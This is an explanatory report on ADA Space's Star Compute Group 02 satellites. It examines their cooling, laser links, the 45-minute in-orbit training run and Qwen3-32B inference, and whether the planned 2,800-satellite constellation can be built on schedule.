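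A satellite's own mass can absorb heat for a while, so a short test at low power is a weak test of the radiators. How demanding the 45-minute training run was therefore depends on how much heat the processors produced. At 2 kilowatts, a 400 kg satellite would have warmed by only about 15 degrees during the run, even if it lost no heat. At 10 kilowatts, it would have warmed by about 76 degrees under the same assumption, and the chips would almost certainly have overheated.

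A convincing test of continuous operation would last several orbits, until the temperatures stopped rising. The date would also matter, because the satellites had about three weeks of unbroken sunlight after launch before the shadow season probably began. In late November, they would have spent nearly 19 minutes of every orbit in shadow, and the computer would have needed a large battery to keep running. The announcements don't say when or for how long CAICT tested the cooling system.

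They also attribute the system to Group 02 as a whole, without saying how many of the eight satellites carry it. It is unlikely that all eight do, because six of them have small solar panels.

The liquid's flow rate and its temperatures entering and leaving the radiator would be enough to work out how much heat the system removed. If the loop contains water, for instance, a flow of a quarter of a litre per second would mean about 10 kilowatts if the temperature dropped by 10 degrees, and about 2 kilowatts if it dropped by 2 degrees.

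## How do the satellites send data to each other and to the ground?

ADA Space equipped Group 02 to send data by laser between satellites and to the ground. It has not published the lasers' speed or range, and the test results of November 2026 don't cover them. The company has said that the eight satellites will form a network with Group 01, but has not explained how. The two groups' orbits probably allow only brief laser contacts.

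### How two satellites find and hold each other

A laser terminal is a small telescope that sends a beam of infrared light to its partner and collects the beam that comes back. Rapid changes in the light carry the data. Even a laser beam spreads, and its width at a distance *L* is roughly

$$w \approx \frac{\lambda}{D}\,L$$

where *λ* is the wavelength and *D* the width of the telescope. Many terminals use light of 1.55 micrometres. With a telescope 8 cm wide, about the size of a teacup, the beam is 29 metres across after 1,500 km. Hitting a satellite with it takes the same accuracy as hitting a coin from a kilometre away.

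No satellite knows its own orientation that well in advance. If the direction to the partner is uncertain by a tenth of a degree, the partner could be anywhere in a patch 2.6 km across, which is large enough for about 6,400 such beams side by side. Engineers call the solution acquisition, pointing and tracking, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Key Technology and Prospect of Inter-satellite Laser Communication*, treat the three as one system. A typical sequence is:

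1. Each satellite's computer calculates the partner's direction from the two orbits and turns the terminal towards it.
2. One terminal sweeps the uncertain patch in a spiral. A beam ten times as wide needs only about 64 positions to cover it, but is fainter.
3. When the light reaches the partner, a camera there measures where it came from, and the partner sends its own beam back.
4. Both terminals centre on the light they receive and switch to the narrow beam that carries data.
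5. A small, fast mirror in each terminal then corrects the aim hundreds or thousands of times a second.

The mirror has to cancel the satellite's own vibrations as well as follow the partner satellite. This could be harder on the Libra 32P than on an ordinary satellite, because a coolant pump and large unfolded panels can shake the spacecraft.

A terminal also has to aim slightly ahead of the other satellite's apparent position, because light takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,500 km and the satellite moves before a reply reaches it. For two satellites in the same orbit, the sideways shift over the round trip is more than 16 metres, over half the width of the beam.

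### Why lasers carry more than radio

A radio beam spreads much more than a laser beam because its wavelength is thousands of times longer. At 26 gigahertz, a common frequency for fast satellite radio, a half-metre dish produces a beam about 35 km across at 1,500 km. A laser of the same power therefore delivers over a million times as much energy to each square metre at that distance.

Lasers also have far more room for data. The maximum rate of a link is

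$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where *B* is the width of the frequency band and *S/N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Many imaging satellites send their pictures in a radio band 375 megahertz wide. If the signal is 31 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 1.9 gigabits a second, or twice that if the radio uses both polarizations. The infrared band that ordinary fibre-optic equipment uses is about 4,400 gigahertz wide, and a simple 100-gigabit signal takes up about 2 percent of it.

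A Jilin-1 satellite run by Chang Guang, a Chinese operator, sent data to the ground by laser at 10 gigabits a second, ten times the previous radio record, according to Payload's *Chinese Satellite Achieves High-Speed Space-to-Ground Laser Comms*. The company later reached 100 gigabits a second with a satellite launched in June 2023, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *China's CGST announces 100 Gbps space-ground laser transmission* reports. At that rate, the 900 gigabytes of pictures in the earlier downlink example would take 72 seconds to send.

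Chinese researchers are already testing equipment roughly ten times as fast. 第一财经's *面向6G卫星网络 我国完成Tbps级星地激光通信地面无线实验验证* (2026) describes a trial of terabit-class technology at a ground station in Miyun, near Beijing. The trial took place on the ground, so it didn't test whether a terminal can hold that speed while following a satellite.

### Why cloud stops the beam

Cloud droplets are several times larger than the wavelength of the infrared light, so they scatter it in all directions. A fairly thick cloud can leave less than one part in 20,000 of the beam on its original path. Radio waves with a wavelength of a centimetre or more are far longer than the droplets are wide, so they pass through with little loss. There is no weather between satellites, so clouds affect only the links to the ground.

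Operators can build several ground stations far apart and use whichever has a clear sky. If each of three sites is cloudy 40 percent of the time and their weather is unrelated, all three are cloudy at once about 6 percent of the time. A satellite in low orbit may still have to wait hours to pass over a clear site unless it can relay the data through another satellite.

Radio is the other backup. China's first operational laser ground station, on the high Pamir Plateau, has a telescope half a metre wide. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *laser antenna* (2025), the station is part of a plan to combine laser links with microwave links, which use short radio waves. A working computing constellation probably needs both, with lasers for bulk data and radio for urgent warnings that can't wait for clear skies.

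### What is known about Group 02's terminals

东方财富网 reports that ADA Space calls the laser equipment "high-speed", but the launch announcements don't give a data rate, a range, a maker or the number of terminals on each satellite. Group 01's terminals were designed for 100 gigabits a second, so a similar speed is a reasonable guess for Group 02.

The most likely maker of the laser terminals is Xingyao Guangyu, ADA Space's expected partner for the satellites after Group 01. Haixing Guanglian (HiStarlink), which worked on Group 01, could also have made them. It and ADA Space jointly built the Xingshidai-20 satellite to test a two-way laser terminal (Zhao, 2024, *Lasers used to speed up data transfer from space*).

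The eight satellites could not link directly to their neighbours if they were spaced evenly around their orbit, because they would be about 5,300 km apart and the straight line between them would touch the Earth's surface. If they flew 1,500 km apart instead, they would form a chain covering about a quarter of the orbit, with seven links and 14 terminals, one at each end of each link.

Such a chain would be useful even if the satellites did no joint computing. A ground station can communicate with one satellite for about 12 minutes at most, but it could stay connected to some part of the chain for about half an hour. A satellite that had gone out of view could keep sending data through the ones behind it.

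The satellites would need to adjust their orbits to keep the chain together. Two satellites whose average heights differ by 1 km drift apart by about 140 km a day, because the lower one orbits faster. A pair that started side by side would drift beyond a 1,500 km range in about 11 days.

#### Have they made a link yet?

智通财经 lists three results from CAICT, covering computing, cooling and training. The lack of a laser result isn't a sign that the lasers have failed. 界面新闻 calls these results the "first batch", and 凤凰网 reports that ADA Space said on launch day it would publish results from the group's tests when appropriate. Group 01's team took up to nine months to report links between six satellites, and Group 02 had been in orbit for only six weeks.

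ADA Space has since announced a communication test with China Telecom's AI research institute. On 2 December 2026, 东方财富网's *国星宇航联合中国电信完成首次智传网调用太空算力* reported that the two had used a Star Compute satellite to rebuild high-definition video from a stream of tokens and send the video to the ground. The article doesn't name the satellite or say whether the link was laser or radio.

Radio would easily have been enough. The method makes the video about 40 times smaller and reportedly works on links slower than 100 kilobits a second. Without it, the video would need up to about 4 megabits a second, which is roughly what an ordinary high-definition stream uses and a tiny fraction of what a satellite radio can carry.

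Yusuan Xinghe, the Guangzhou company that claims two satellites from this launch, also plans to connect the satellites in its Pazhou group by laser and split the work of large models between them. 南方都市报's *探索“天数天算”，琶洲太空智算星组两颗算力卫星成功发射* (2026) describes both capabilities as industry firsts that the group "achieves". The article appeared about three hours after liftoff, so these can only have been design goals for the group's first two satellites.

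### The two Lanta satellites on the same rocket

More is known about the lasers on Lanta Intelligence's two test satellites. Their predecessors, Guangchuan-01 and 02, have worked in orbit since November 2024. According to 宋, they sent data by laser at 400 gigabits a second and held stable links for long periods in several situations. The article doesn't give the distance for the 400-gigabit test, which matters because a receiver twice as far away collects only a quarter of the light.

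Lanta also tested a relay with China Mobile's research institute, sending data between satellites by laser and then to the ground by microwave. This avoids the cloud problem, but the microwave link limits the overall speed. A satellite that receives 400 gigabits a second but can send down only one has to store nearly all the data.

The new pair, Guangchuan-03 and 04, tests larger optics and a module that combines the laser terminal with a router. Doubling the width of the telescopes at both ends makes the beam half as wide and gives the receiver four times the area, so the receiver collects 16 times as much light. The same signal could then cross four times the distance, but the terminals have to point twice as accurately.

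A router is useful when data has to cross more than one link. It reads each packet's destination and sends the packet to the right terminal, so satellites in the middle of a chain can relay data without using their main computers.

The Lanta pair probably won't connect with ADA Space's eight satellites. Neither company has announced a joint test, and the pair's published tasks concern Lanta's own technology. 翁 describes their work as testing the "highway" for a space computing network, but that doesn't necessarily mean they belong to Star Compute.

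A link would still be physically possible. All ten satellites launched on the same rocket, so they are probably in nearly the same orbital plane, but they would need matching terminals, with compatible wavelengths, signal formats and search procedures. Spacecraft built for very different jobs can link when their equipment matches. For example, Photonics Spectra's *Laser communication is ushering in a silent revolution* (2026) mentions that SpaceX tested a laser link between a crewed Dragon capsule and its Starlink satellites in September 2024.

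### Why link speed matters for joint training

ADA Space hopes a laser network will let it coordinate computing across several spacecraft, Deng reports. Training a model is the most demanding case. In the simplest method, each satellite holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the satellites exchange their gradients and average them to keep the copies identical.

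Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters. A full set of gradients, with one 16-bit number per parameter, is about 525 gigabits. The table shows how long two satellites would take to exchange their sets if both sent at the same time. The last column assumes each satellite processes 100,000 tokens per step, which takes about 6 seconds at the 3.2 PFLOPS estimated earlier for the Libra 32P.

| Link | Speed each way | Time to exchange | Share of each step spent waiting |
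|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1 gigabit/s | 525 seconds | 99% |
| Laser, as designed for Group 01 | 100 gigabits/s | 5.2 seconds | 46% |
| Laser, as tested by Lanta | 400 gigabits/s | 1.3 seconds | 18% |
| Cables between two DGX H100 servers | 3,200 gigabits/s | 0.16 seconds | 3% |

At 100 gigabits a second, two satellites would therefore process only slightly more data than one working alone. Adding more satellites slows the exchange. A chain of eight would need about 9 seconds using a standard method in which each satellite passes pieces of the gradients to its neighbours.

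Slow links make joint training harder but still possible. Engineers can reduce the waiting by sending the first gradients while the computer is still calculating the rest, or by processing more data between exchanges. With a million tokens per step, the wait at 100 gigabits a second falls to 8 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained language models on separate groups of machines that exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, with little loss of quality.

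The eight satellites can't train Qwen3-32B together in this way, regardless of their links, because only the Libra 32P appears to have a powerful enough computer. The lasers could more realistically send the Libra 32P pictures from the other seven. A 1-gigabyte picture takes 0.08 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second, and the Libra 32P would take about six seconds to process it, so a laser a tenth as fast would be enough.

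### Will Group 02 really network with Group 01?

ADA Space said before the launch that the eight satellites would "network in coordination" with Group 01, 第一财经 reports. This could mean direct laser links, or it could mean that a ground control centre gives each job to the best-placed satellite, which needs no link between satellites.

The orbits support the second reading. The launch times suggest that the two orbital planes cross at about 70 degrees. If both rockets flew south, as they probably did, satellites in different planes meet closer to head-on than side by side at the crossing points, with a relative speed of about 12.5 km a second.

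If the two groups fly at the same height, a satellite from one group and a satellite from the other stay within 1,500 km of each other for only about four minutes, twice per orbit, even if they arrive together at the point where their orbits cross. If one arrives more than about six minutes after the other, they never come that close. Terminals with a longer range would allow longer contact, but the Earth blocks the line of sight beyond about 4,800 km, which limits the best contact to about 13 minutes.

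In four minutes at 100 gigabits a second, a satellite could send up to 3 terabytes, more than the average storage on a Group 01 satellite. The groups could send each other pictures or copies of a model if their terminals are compatible. They couldn't train a model together if that required constant data exchange, because the link would be down for most of every orbit.

光明日报's *太空互联网离我们还有多远？“在轨AI”把算力搬上天* (2026) describes scheduling work across satellites as a separate step from connecting them. Satellites of different designs need common interfaces, and operators need ways to divide up computing power and storage, move a job when a satellite fails and keep track of model versions. They need these even if they schedule the work from the ground.

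Group 01 seems to have made little progress in linking its satellites in 2026. In September, 光明日报 reported that six satellites were linked and three were sharing work, the same figures the team had given in February. Since half of Group 01 had apparently still not joined its laser network, the two groups will most likely begin by sharing jobs through ground stations.

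## What AI work have the satellites done in orbit?

One of the eight satellites, the Libra 32P, has trained an AI model in orbit for 45 minutes and 33 seconds. It has also trained and run Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's language model with 32.8 billion parameters. ADA Space announced both results on 25 November 2026, six weeks after the launch, and CAICT confirmed them. ADA Space hasn't said whether the 45-minute run used Qwen3-32B. If it did, the run was long enough to adapt the model to a new task, but it processed at most about 1/200,000 of the amount of text Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3.

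### What CAICT confirmed

智通财经 lists two separate training results. In the first, a satellite trained Qwen3-32B and ran it as an inference service. In the second, a full-parameter training run continued without interruption for 45 minutes and 33 seconds within a single orbit, and the error fell steadily. ACN Newswire credits that run to the Libra satellite. The press release calls it a world record, but reports that CAICT found the technical approach "initially feasible".

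CAICT can't attach its own instruments to a satellite in orbit, so it must have worked from data the satellite sent down, most likely through ADA Space's own systems. An outside check of that data is still useful, but it is weaker than a laboratory test, in which the tester controls the machine.

界面新闻 reports that most earlier AI tests in space stopped at inference or light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small share of a model's parameters. Starcloud was an exception. In December 2025, it trained nanoGPT, a small language model, on the works of Shakespeare aboard its H100 satellite, according to 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026). The usual Shakespeare version of nanoGPT has about 10 million parameters, roughly 1/3,000 as many as Qwen3-32B.

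### One training step

We can work through the training cycle in numbers using a model with one parameter. Suppose the model multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 2. The training data contains the input 3, for which the right answer is 9.

1. **Forward pass.** The model calculates 2 × 3 = 6.
2. **Error.** The answer is 3 too low. Squaring the difference gives a loss of 9.
3. **Backward pass.** The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so a small increase in *w* would reduce the loss.
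4. **Weight update.** The computer moves *w* against the gradient by a small fraction of it, say a hundredth, which makes *w* 2.18.

With the new parameter the model answers 6.54, and the loss drops from 9 to about 6.1.

A language model does the same with billions of parameters at once, but it measures the error differently. For each position in a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is

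$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p<sub>t</sub>* the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position *t*. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 10 percent, the loss is 2.30. At 20 percent it is 1.61.

Most developers also replace the simple update in step 4 with a method called Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient *g* and another, *v*, of its square. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, the update is

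$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where *η* sets the size of the step, *β*<sub>1</sub> and *β*<sub>2</sub> set how slowly the averages change, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients keep the same sign moves quickly, while one whose gradients keep switching sign hardly moves.

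### Why training needs so much more memory

Adam's two averages take up more memory than the model itself. In a common setup, full-parameter training of Qwen3-32B requires the following:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for 32.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameter | 2 | 66 GB |
| Gradient | 2 | 66 GB |
| Precise copy of the parameter | 4 | 131 GB |
| Average of the gradient | 4 | 131 GB |
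| Average of the squared gradient | 4 | 131 GB |
| Total | 16 | 525 GB |

For inference, Qwen3-32B fits in 33 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If the Libra 32P's chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, like an H100, one chip can run the model, but training it this way takes at least seven. Those chips have to exchange data at every step, and if one fails, the whole run normally stops.

The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass, most of which a computer can discard during inference. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and each passes 5,120 numbers per token to the next. Even if the computer keeps only the input to each layer, in 16-bit form, and recalculates everything else, it has to store about 0.66 megabytes per token. A step of 100,000 tokens would add 66 gigabytes and bring the total to about 590 gigabytes. That would fit into the 640 gigabytes of memory in the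 Nvidia server whose rating the Libra 32P matches.

Engineers can cut the total from 525 to 328 gigabytes by storing Adam's averages in one byte each. They can also move the averages and the precise copy to the host computer's ordinary memory, which leaves 131 gigabytes on the AI chips but slows each update.

LoRA, a popular light fine-tuning method, saves far more memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones, often less than 1 percent of the total. Training Qwen3-32B this way takes little more than the 66 gigabytes needed for its working copy. LoRA would be a sensible way to adapt a model on a satellite, but it doesn't count as full-parameter training.

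### Did the 45-minute run use Qwen3-32B?

The satellite probably trained Qwen3-32B during its 45-minute run, but ADA Space has not said so. Its announcement mentions Qwen3-32B only in the item on computing power and names no model in the separate item on the run. Eastmoney (东方财富网) also keeps the two apart. *Proyecto chino “Cómputo Estelar” completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA* (Deng and Li, 2026) says only that the satellite trained an AI model for 45 minutes. Jiemian News (界面新闻) comes closest to connecting them. It says that continuous full-parameter training of a medium-sized or larger foundation model is known to be difficult, then describes the work on Qwen3-32B as a full training loop.

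The memory estimate supports this reading, since a machine like the Nvidia server could do the job. It is odd, though, that ADA Space didn't use the headline "45 minutes of full-parameter training on a 32-billion-parameter model", which would have been better than either result alone. The company could have adapted Qwen3-32B with a method such as LoRA and used a much smaller model for the 45-minute run, and both items in the announcement would still be true.

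ADA Space has not disclosed the training data, the batch size (the amount of data per update) or the starting point for training. If the model was Qwen3-32B, training most likely started from Alibaba's finished version. ADA Space probably loaded it before launch, because sending it up by radio could take many hours of contact with ground stations.

### How much training fits into 45 minutes?

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The number of tokens that a satellite can process is therefore

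$$D = \frac{F\,u\,t}{6N}$$

where *F* is the nominal computing power, *u* the fraction of it that the satellite really uses, *t* the time and *N* now the number of parameters. The run lasted 2,733 seconds. At 32 PFLOPS, the ceiling is 8.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If the satellite used 40 percent of that on Qwen3-32B, it processed about 180 million tokens.

Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens to pretrain Qwen3. The share is smaller still if the 32 PFLOPS rating includes Nvidia's allowance for skipped zeros, or if the satellite trained with 16-bit numbers:

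| Peak rate during training | Tokens in the run at 40 percent use | Share of Qwen3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 32 PFLOPS, the nominal rating | 180 million | 1/200,000 |
| 16 PFLOPS, without skipped zeros | 89 million | 1/400,000 |
| 8 PFLOPS, also with 16-bit numbers | 44 million | 1/810,000 |

At the lowest of these rates, the Libra 32P would take about 70 years to repeat Qwen3's pretraining, so it can't practically train a model like Qwen3 from scratch.

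Adapting an existing model is much more realistic. To train a language model to follow a particular kind of instruction, a developer might use 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 25 million tokens in total. Even at the lowest rate, the satellite could have processed the whole set once and most of it a second time.

Training in orbit makes more sense for pictures than for text, because the pictures are already there. In the same 45 minutes, an image model with 8 billion parameters would train on about 180 million tokens, or about 140 of the 1-gigabyte pictures in the earlier example. The satellite could adapt the model to a new camera or to snow without sending those pictures down. Someone would still have to label the pictures, unless engineers used a method that needs no labels, such as hiding part of a picture and training the model to fill it in.

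On the ground, the job would cost about $15, since eight H100s running for 45 minutes use about six GPU-hours, at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. The run is valuable for what engineers learn from it about the satellite.

### What the falling error shows

A falling error is decent evidence that the training loop worked. If the chips had miscalculated the gradients or radiation had badly corrupted the parameters, the error would normally have stalled, fluctuated or risen sharply. The satellite also had to keep its processors, memory and cooling running together for the whole run, which few spacecraft have done under this kind of load.

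The drop in training loss is weak evidence that the model became better at anything, because a model can lower its loss by memorising a small set of texts that it sees repeatedly. Developers therefore also measure the loss on texts kept out of the training data. ADA Space has not reported such a measurement.

The starting point matters too, because "steadily falling" could describe the loss of either a new model or a finished one. A new model with random parameters gives each of Qwen3's roughly 150,000 possible tokens about the same probability, so its loss starts near 11.9. The loss drops quickly at first, as the model learns which tokens are common, but the model would still produce gibberish after 45 minutes. A finished model's loss starts much lower and falls slowly.

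ADA Space could settle most of this by running the same job on the ground, with the same data in the same order, and publishing both loss curves. If the curves nearly coincide, the satellite trains as well as an ordinary server. The company could also send the trained model down for others to test. In 16-bit form, the download would take just under nine minutes at 1 gigabit a second, short enough for one good pass over a ground station.

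### Running Qwen3-32B

The inference result is harder to judge because ADA Space has published no prompts, answers or speeds. The model is about 50 times the size of the Qwen3 version that probably runs on Group 01, so running it at all shows a clear increase in capacity.

The Libra 32P would gain most in speed from powerful chips. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read every parameter from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 100 tokens a second for a single user when running Qwen3-32B stored in 33 gigabytes. Eight chips sharing the work could in theory reach about 800. A computer can also serve many users each time it reads the parameters, which is how data centres reach much higher totals.

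For a person on the ground, the wait for the satellite to come into range would usually matter more than the speed of its answers.

### The comparison with Google's satellite

ADA Space compares its run with Google's Project Suncatcher prototype, which ADA Space says can run for at most about 15 minutes at a time. The prototype went into orbit on 1 October 2026, two weeks before Group 02. At the end of October, it ran Google's Gemma 4 model and returned a haiku. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls this the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit.

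The 15-minute figure dates from before Google's satellite had run anything. On launch day, NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reported that the chips would run Gemma for 15 minutes at a time because of heat. A newer figure was available by 1 November. *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the satellite can use one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes, because it generates at most 1 kilowatt. ADA Space was still using the 15-minute figure more than three weeks later.

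Accounts differ on why the satellite pauses after each run. Deng and Li blame heat, as does 新智元, while IT之家 cites both heat and power. 杨 (2026) writes in *谷歌太空原型数据中心完成在轨 AI 测试，卫星 TPU 生成太空主题俳句* that the satellite has to go to sleep and recharge each time. Stanciuc quotes a Google DeepMind employee as saying that the model ran on stored solar energy, which fits a battery limit. Most likely the pause lets the satellite both cool down and recharge.

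The Libra's run is more than twice as long as the newer limit, so it exceeds both figures. 智通财经's version of the announcement also concludes that the run exceeded the continuous training time of Google's satellite, but Google has reported only inference on its satellite, so there is no training time to exceed. Starcloud would be the natural rival for a training record, but it probably doesn't hold one, because nanoGPT's usual Shakespeare run takes only a few minutes on a modern GPU.

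The two spacecraft are also built for different purposes. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google's satellite is the size of a refrigerator and that Beals called it "a very minimal test" of whether the chips work in space. The Libra 32P's cooling system is designed for ten times the power that Google's satellite generates. Six of the other October satellites, with solar panels that produce about 1 kilowatt, would be a closer match for Google's satellite, but ADA Space has not published how long they can compute without a break.

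Computing time per day would be a more useful measure than the longest single run, but neither company has published it. A satellite that computes for 20 minutes on each of its 15 daily orbits runs for five hours a day, while one that computes for 45 minutes and then needs a day to recover averages less than an hour.

### Why did the run last about half an orbit?

The run took up 48 percent of a 95-minute orbit. For most satellites, that would suggest the computer stopped when the satellite flew into the dark, but this is an unlikely explanation in a dawn-dusk orbit. 9to5Google's *Google’s next moonshot is putting TPUs in space with ‘Project Suncatcher’* gives near-continuous power as the reason Google wants this kind of orbit for its own satellites. Until about early November, the Libra 32P probably didn't pass through Earth's shadow at all. Even in late November, it would have had about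 76 minutes of continuous sunlight, far more than the run needed.

The battery is more likely to have limited the run, if the satellite's solar panels are too small to run the processors at full power. Heat could also have limited it, although CAICT found that the cooling system can support continuous operation. The run may also have had to fit between two contacts with the ground, since stations on opposite sides of the Earth can contact the same satellite about 47 minutes apart.

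The satellite may instead have stopped because it had processed a fixed amount of data from ADA Space. The run time of 45 minutes and 33 seconds looks more like the time a job happened to take than a timer setting. If so, the satellite could have kept going. A run across several orbits would show whether it can.

### Rebuilding video for China Telecom

The latest AI test is the video experiment with TeleAI, China Telecom's AI research institute, reported on 2 December 2026. An AI model at the sending end turned the video into tokens, which are short codes for parts of a picture, and another model on the satellite generated pictures from them.

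东方财富网 doesn't identify the satellite, which could be any of the 20 in Groups 01 and 02. ADA Space usually mentions the Libra's rating, so its absence here makes one of the others slightly more likely. A video decoder may well be small enough for an older satellite.

The team reviewed the task for safety, uploaded it, ran the model and got the result back within one orbital period, or about an hour and a half. That speed may be the most practical part of the test, because a computing satellite is much more useful if customers can get results that quickly than if each job takes days to schedule.

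The compression reduced only the data sent up to the satellite, by a factor of forty. For one minute of video, the satellite would receive about 0.75 megabytes and send down about 30. An imaging satellite needs to reduce the data it sends down, because its bottleneck is the link to the ground. It would have to turn its own video into codes in orbit and leave the decoding to a computer on Earth, which has plenty of electricity.

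Decoding in orbit makes sense mainly when the sender has a very weak connection and the receiver has a fast one but no computer that can run the model. For example, a ship in distress could send codes to a satellite, which would decode them into video for a simple receiver elsewhere to show.

The method could also add things that weren't in the original video, because the model generates plausible detail to replace what the compression removed. This hardly matters in a video call, but someone counting boats in a harbour needs to know that each boat was really there. ADA Space and TeleAI haven't reported how closely the rebuilt video matched the original.

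### What are the low-light cameras for?

ADA Space has not released any pictures from the cameras or said what it will use them for, and 凤凰网's launch report gives no purpose for them.

The orbit gives some idea of what the satellites can see. The ground below them is only roughly in "twilight", because the tilt of the Earth's axis moves the line between day and night over the year. If the satellites fly south on the sunset side, as their launch suggests, then in late June they pass over the latitude of Beijing when the Sun is about 10 degrees above the horizon, and the ground is in weak daylight with long shadows. In late December, the Sun is nearly 20 degrees below the horizon when they pass, and the ground is in full night.

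An ordinary camera has trouble even at sunset, when the ground is hundreds of times dimmer than at noon. A longer exposure would blur the picture, because the point under the satellite moves at 7 km a second. If each pixel covers 5 metres of ground, blurring starts after 0.7 milliseconds. A pixel that covers 50 metres can be exposed for ten times as long and collects light from a hundred times the area, so it gets a thousand times as much light. The cameras on Group 02 therefore probably take coarser pictures than a daylight camera would, unless the satellites turn to keep the same spot in view.

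At night, such pictures are useful for finding things that give off light. Scientists already use low-light images from American weather satellites to find fishing boats, gas flares, fires and power cuts after storms. Most of a night picture is black, so a small model on board could pick out the bright points, and the satellite could send down a short list of their positions.

CAICT, too, emphasises disaster warnings. Xie Lina, deputy director of its cloud computing and big data institute, told Deng and Li that computing satellites linked by laser to imaging satellites could cut the time it takes to issue a warning from several hours to seconds. Group 01 has found a fire on its own, but ADA Space has not yet reported that any of the eight new satellites has analysed an image of the Earth.

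## What would it take to reach the planned 2,800 satellites?

ADA Space would have to launch about 27 satellites a month for three years, starting in January 2027, to reach its first large target of 1,000. In May 2026 it told investors it expected to launch 96 in 2027 and 2028 combined. To complete the full plan, it would also need satellites for AI training that are about 78 times as powerful as the Libra 32P, and customers willing to pay several times what computing costs on the ground.

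### What the targets mean for each satellite

According to Wen, ADA Space wants about 1,000 satellites in commercial service before 2030, more than 95 percent of them for inference. By then it also wants to have tested a very large training satellite in orbit. All 2,800 are due before 2035.

The computing targets are "100,000 P class" for inference and "1,000,000 P class" for training. Both are orders of magnitude, so dividing them gives only rough results.

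| | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 2,400 | 400 |
| Target for the group | 100,000 P | 1,000,000 P |
| Average per satellite | 42 P | 2,500 P |
| Compared with the Libra 32P | 1.3 times | 78 times |
| Power at today's efficiency | 13 kW | 780 kW |

The last row assumes that the Libra 32P's computer draws 10 kilowatts, the class of its cooling loop.

The inference target looks technically realistic, but ADA Space's standard satellite would have to be slightly better than its best one now. A fleet of 2,400 satellites like the six with Dongfang Tiansuan's 2-PFLOPS computers would have 4,800 P, less than 5 percent of the target.

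A 780-kilowatt training satellite would need as much power as six or seven of SpaceX's planned AI1 satellites, each of which is about 70 metres across and averages 120 kilowatts, according to Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026). If it needed the same area per kilowatt as estimated earlier for the Libra 32P, it would have about 2,300 square metres of solar panels and 700 to 1,100 square metres of radiators.

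The satellite would also be very heavy. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of the engineering and economics, puts the mass at tens of kilograms per kilowatt. At 20 to 50 kg per kilowatt, the satellite would weigh 16 to 39 tonnes.

Even so, the finished network would not be enormous compared with data centers on the ground. Its 1.1 million P would equal the rated computing power of about 275,000 H100s, less than three times as many as xAI's Colossus had when it opened in 2024.

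### How far better chips could close the gap

To fit 2,500 P into AI1's 120 kilowatts, a training satellite would need chips about 6.5 times as efficient as the Libra 32P's appear to be. The efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, the gain would take five to six years, so such chips could arrive around 2032, in time for the 2035 deadline but not for 2030.

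Each training satellite would need an average of about 2,500 PFLOPS. Nvidia says one rack of the best chips on the ground, 72 Vera Rubin GPUs, can already deliver that for training with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers (FP8), the same rack delivers about 1,200 PFLOPS and draws roughly 200 kilowatts. ADA Space has not said which number format its targets use, so switching from 8 to 4 bits could halve the hardware required without changing those targets.

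US controls on chip exports to China may prevent ADA Space from buying Kyber Galaxy, the space version of this rack. Huawei's Ascend 970 is due to reach 4 PFLOPS in FP8 at the end of 2028, according to the company's roadmap. A training satellite would need 625 of these chips. If each drew one kilowatt, the total would be 625 kilowatts, not much less than the 780 kilowatts needed at today's efficiency.

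ADA Space's own development plans are more modest. It wants to build two test satellites of 128 POPS each, and the most powerful computer on its list of future payloads has about 100 POPS. A training satellite would need 25 of these computers. The company could meet the training target with more, smaller satellites, but the links between them would then have to carry the constant exchange of gradients.

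### The pace of building and launching

Going from 20 satellites at the end of 2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2029 means 980 launched in 36 months. ADA Space's schedule from May 2026 starts much more slowly:

| Year | Satellites | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12 launched | 12 |
| 2026 | 24 expected | 36 |
| 2027 | 36 expected | 72 |
| 2028 | 60 expected | 132 |
| 2029 | 868 needed to reach the target | 1,000 |

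The company calls these its first 100 satellites, although they add up to 132. To keep exactly to this schedule, it would have to launch more than 14 times as many satellites in 2029 as in 2028. It is also already behind, as Star Compute has gained eight satellites in 2026, or 13 if Group 03 launches before the end of the year.

The 1,000-satellite target is therefore very unlikely to be met on time. The investors' version of the plan is also vaguer than the public one. It describes a network that grows "without reliance on a fixed deployment scale", with radio frequencies and orbits for "up to" 2,800 satellites.

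ADA Space's factory plans follow the slower schedule. The company expects its sites to produce 60 satellites a year by 2028, including 20 from a Shenzhen centre that was still being planned in May. The 1,000-satellite target requires about 327 a year. The company's 3D-printing plant in Chongzhou is closer to that rate, with a capacity of about 200 sets of structural parts a year.

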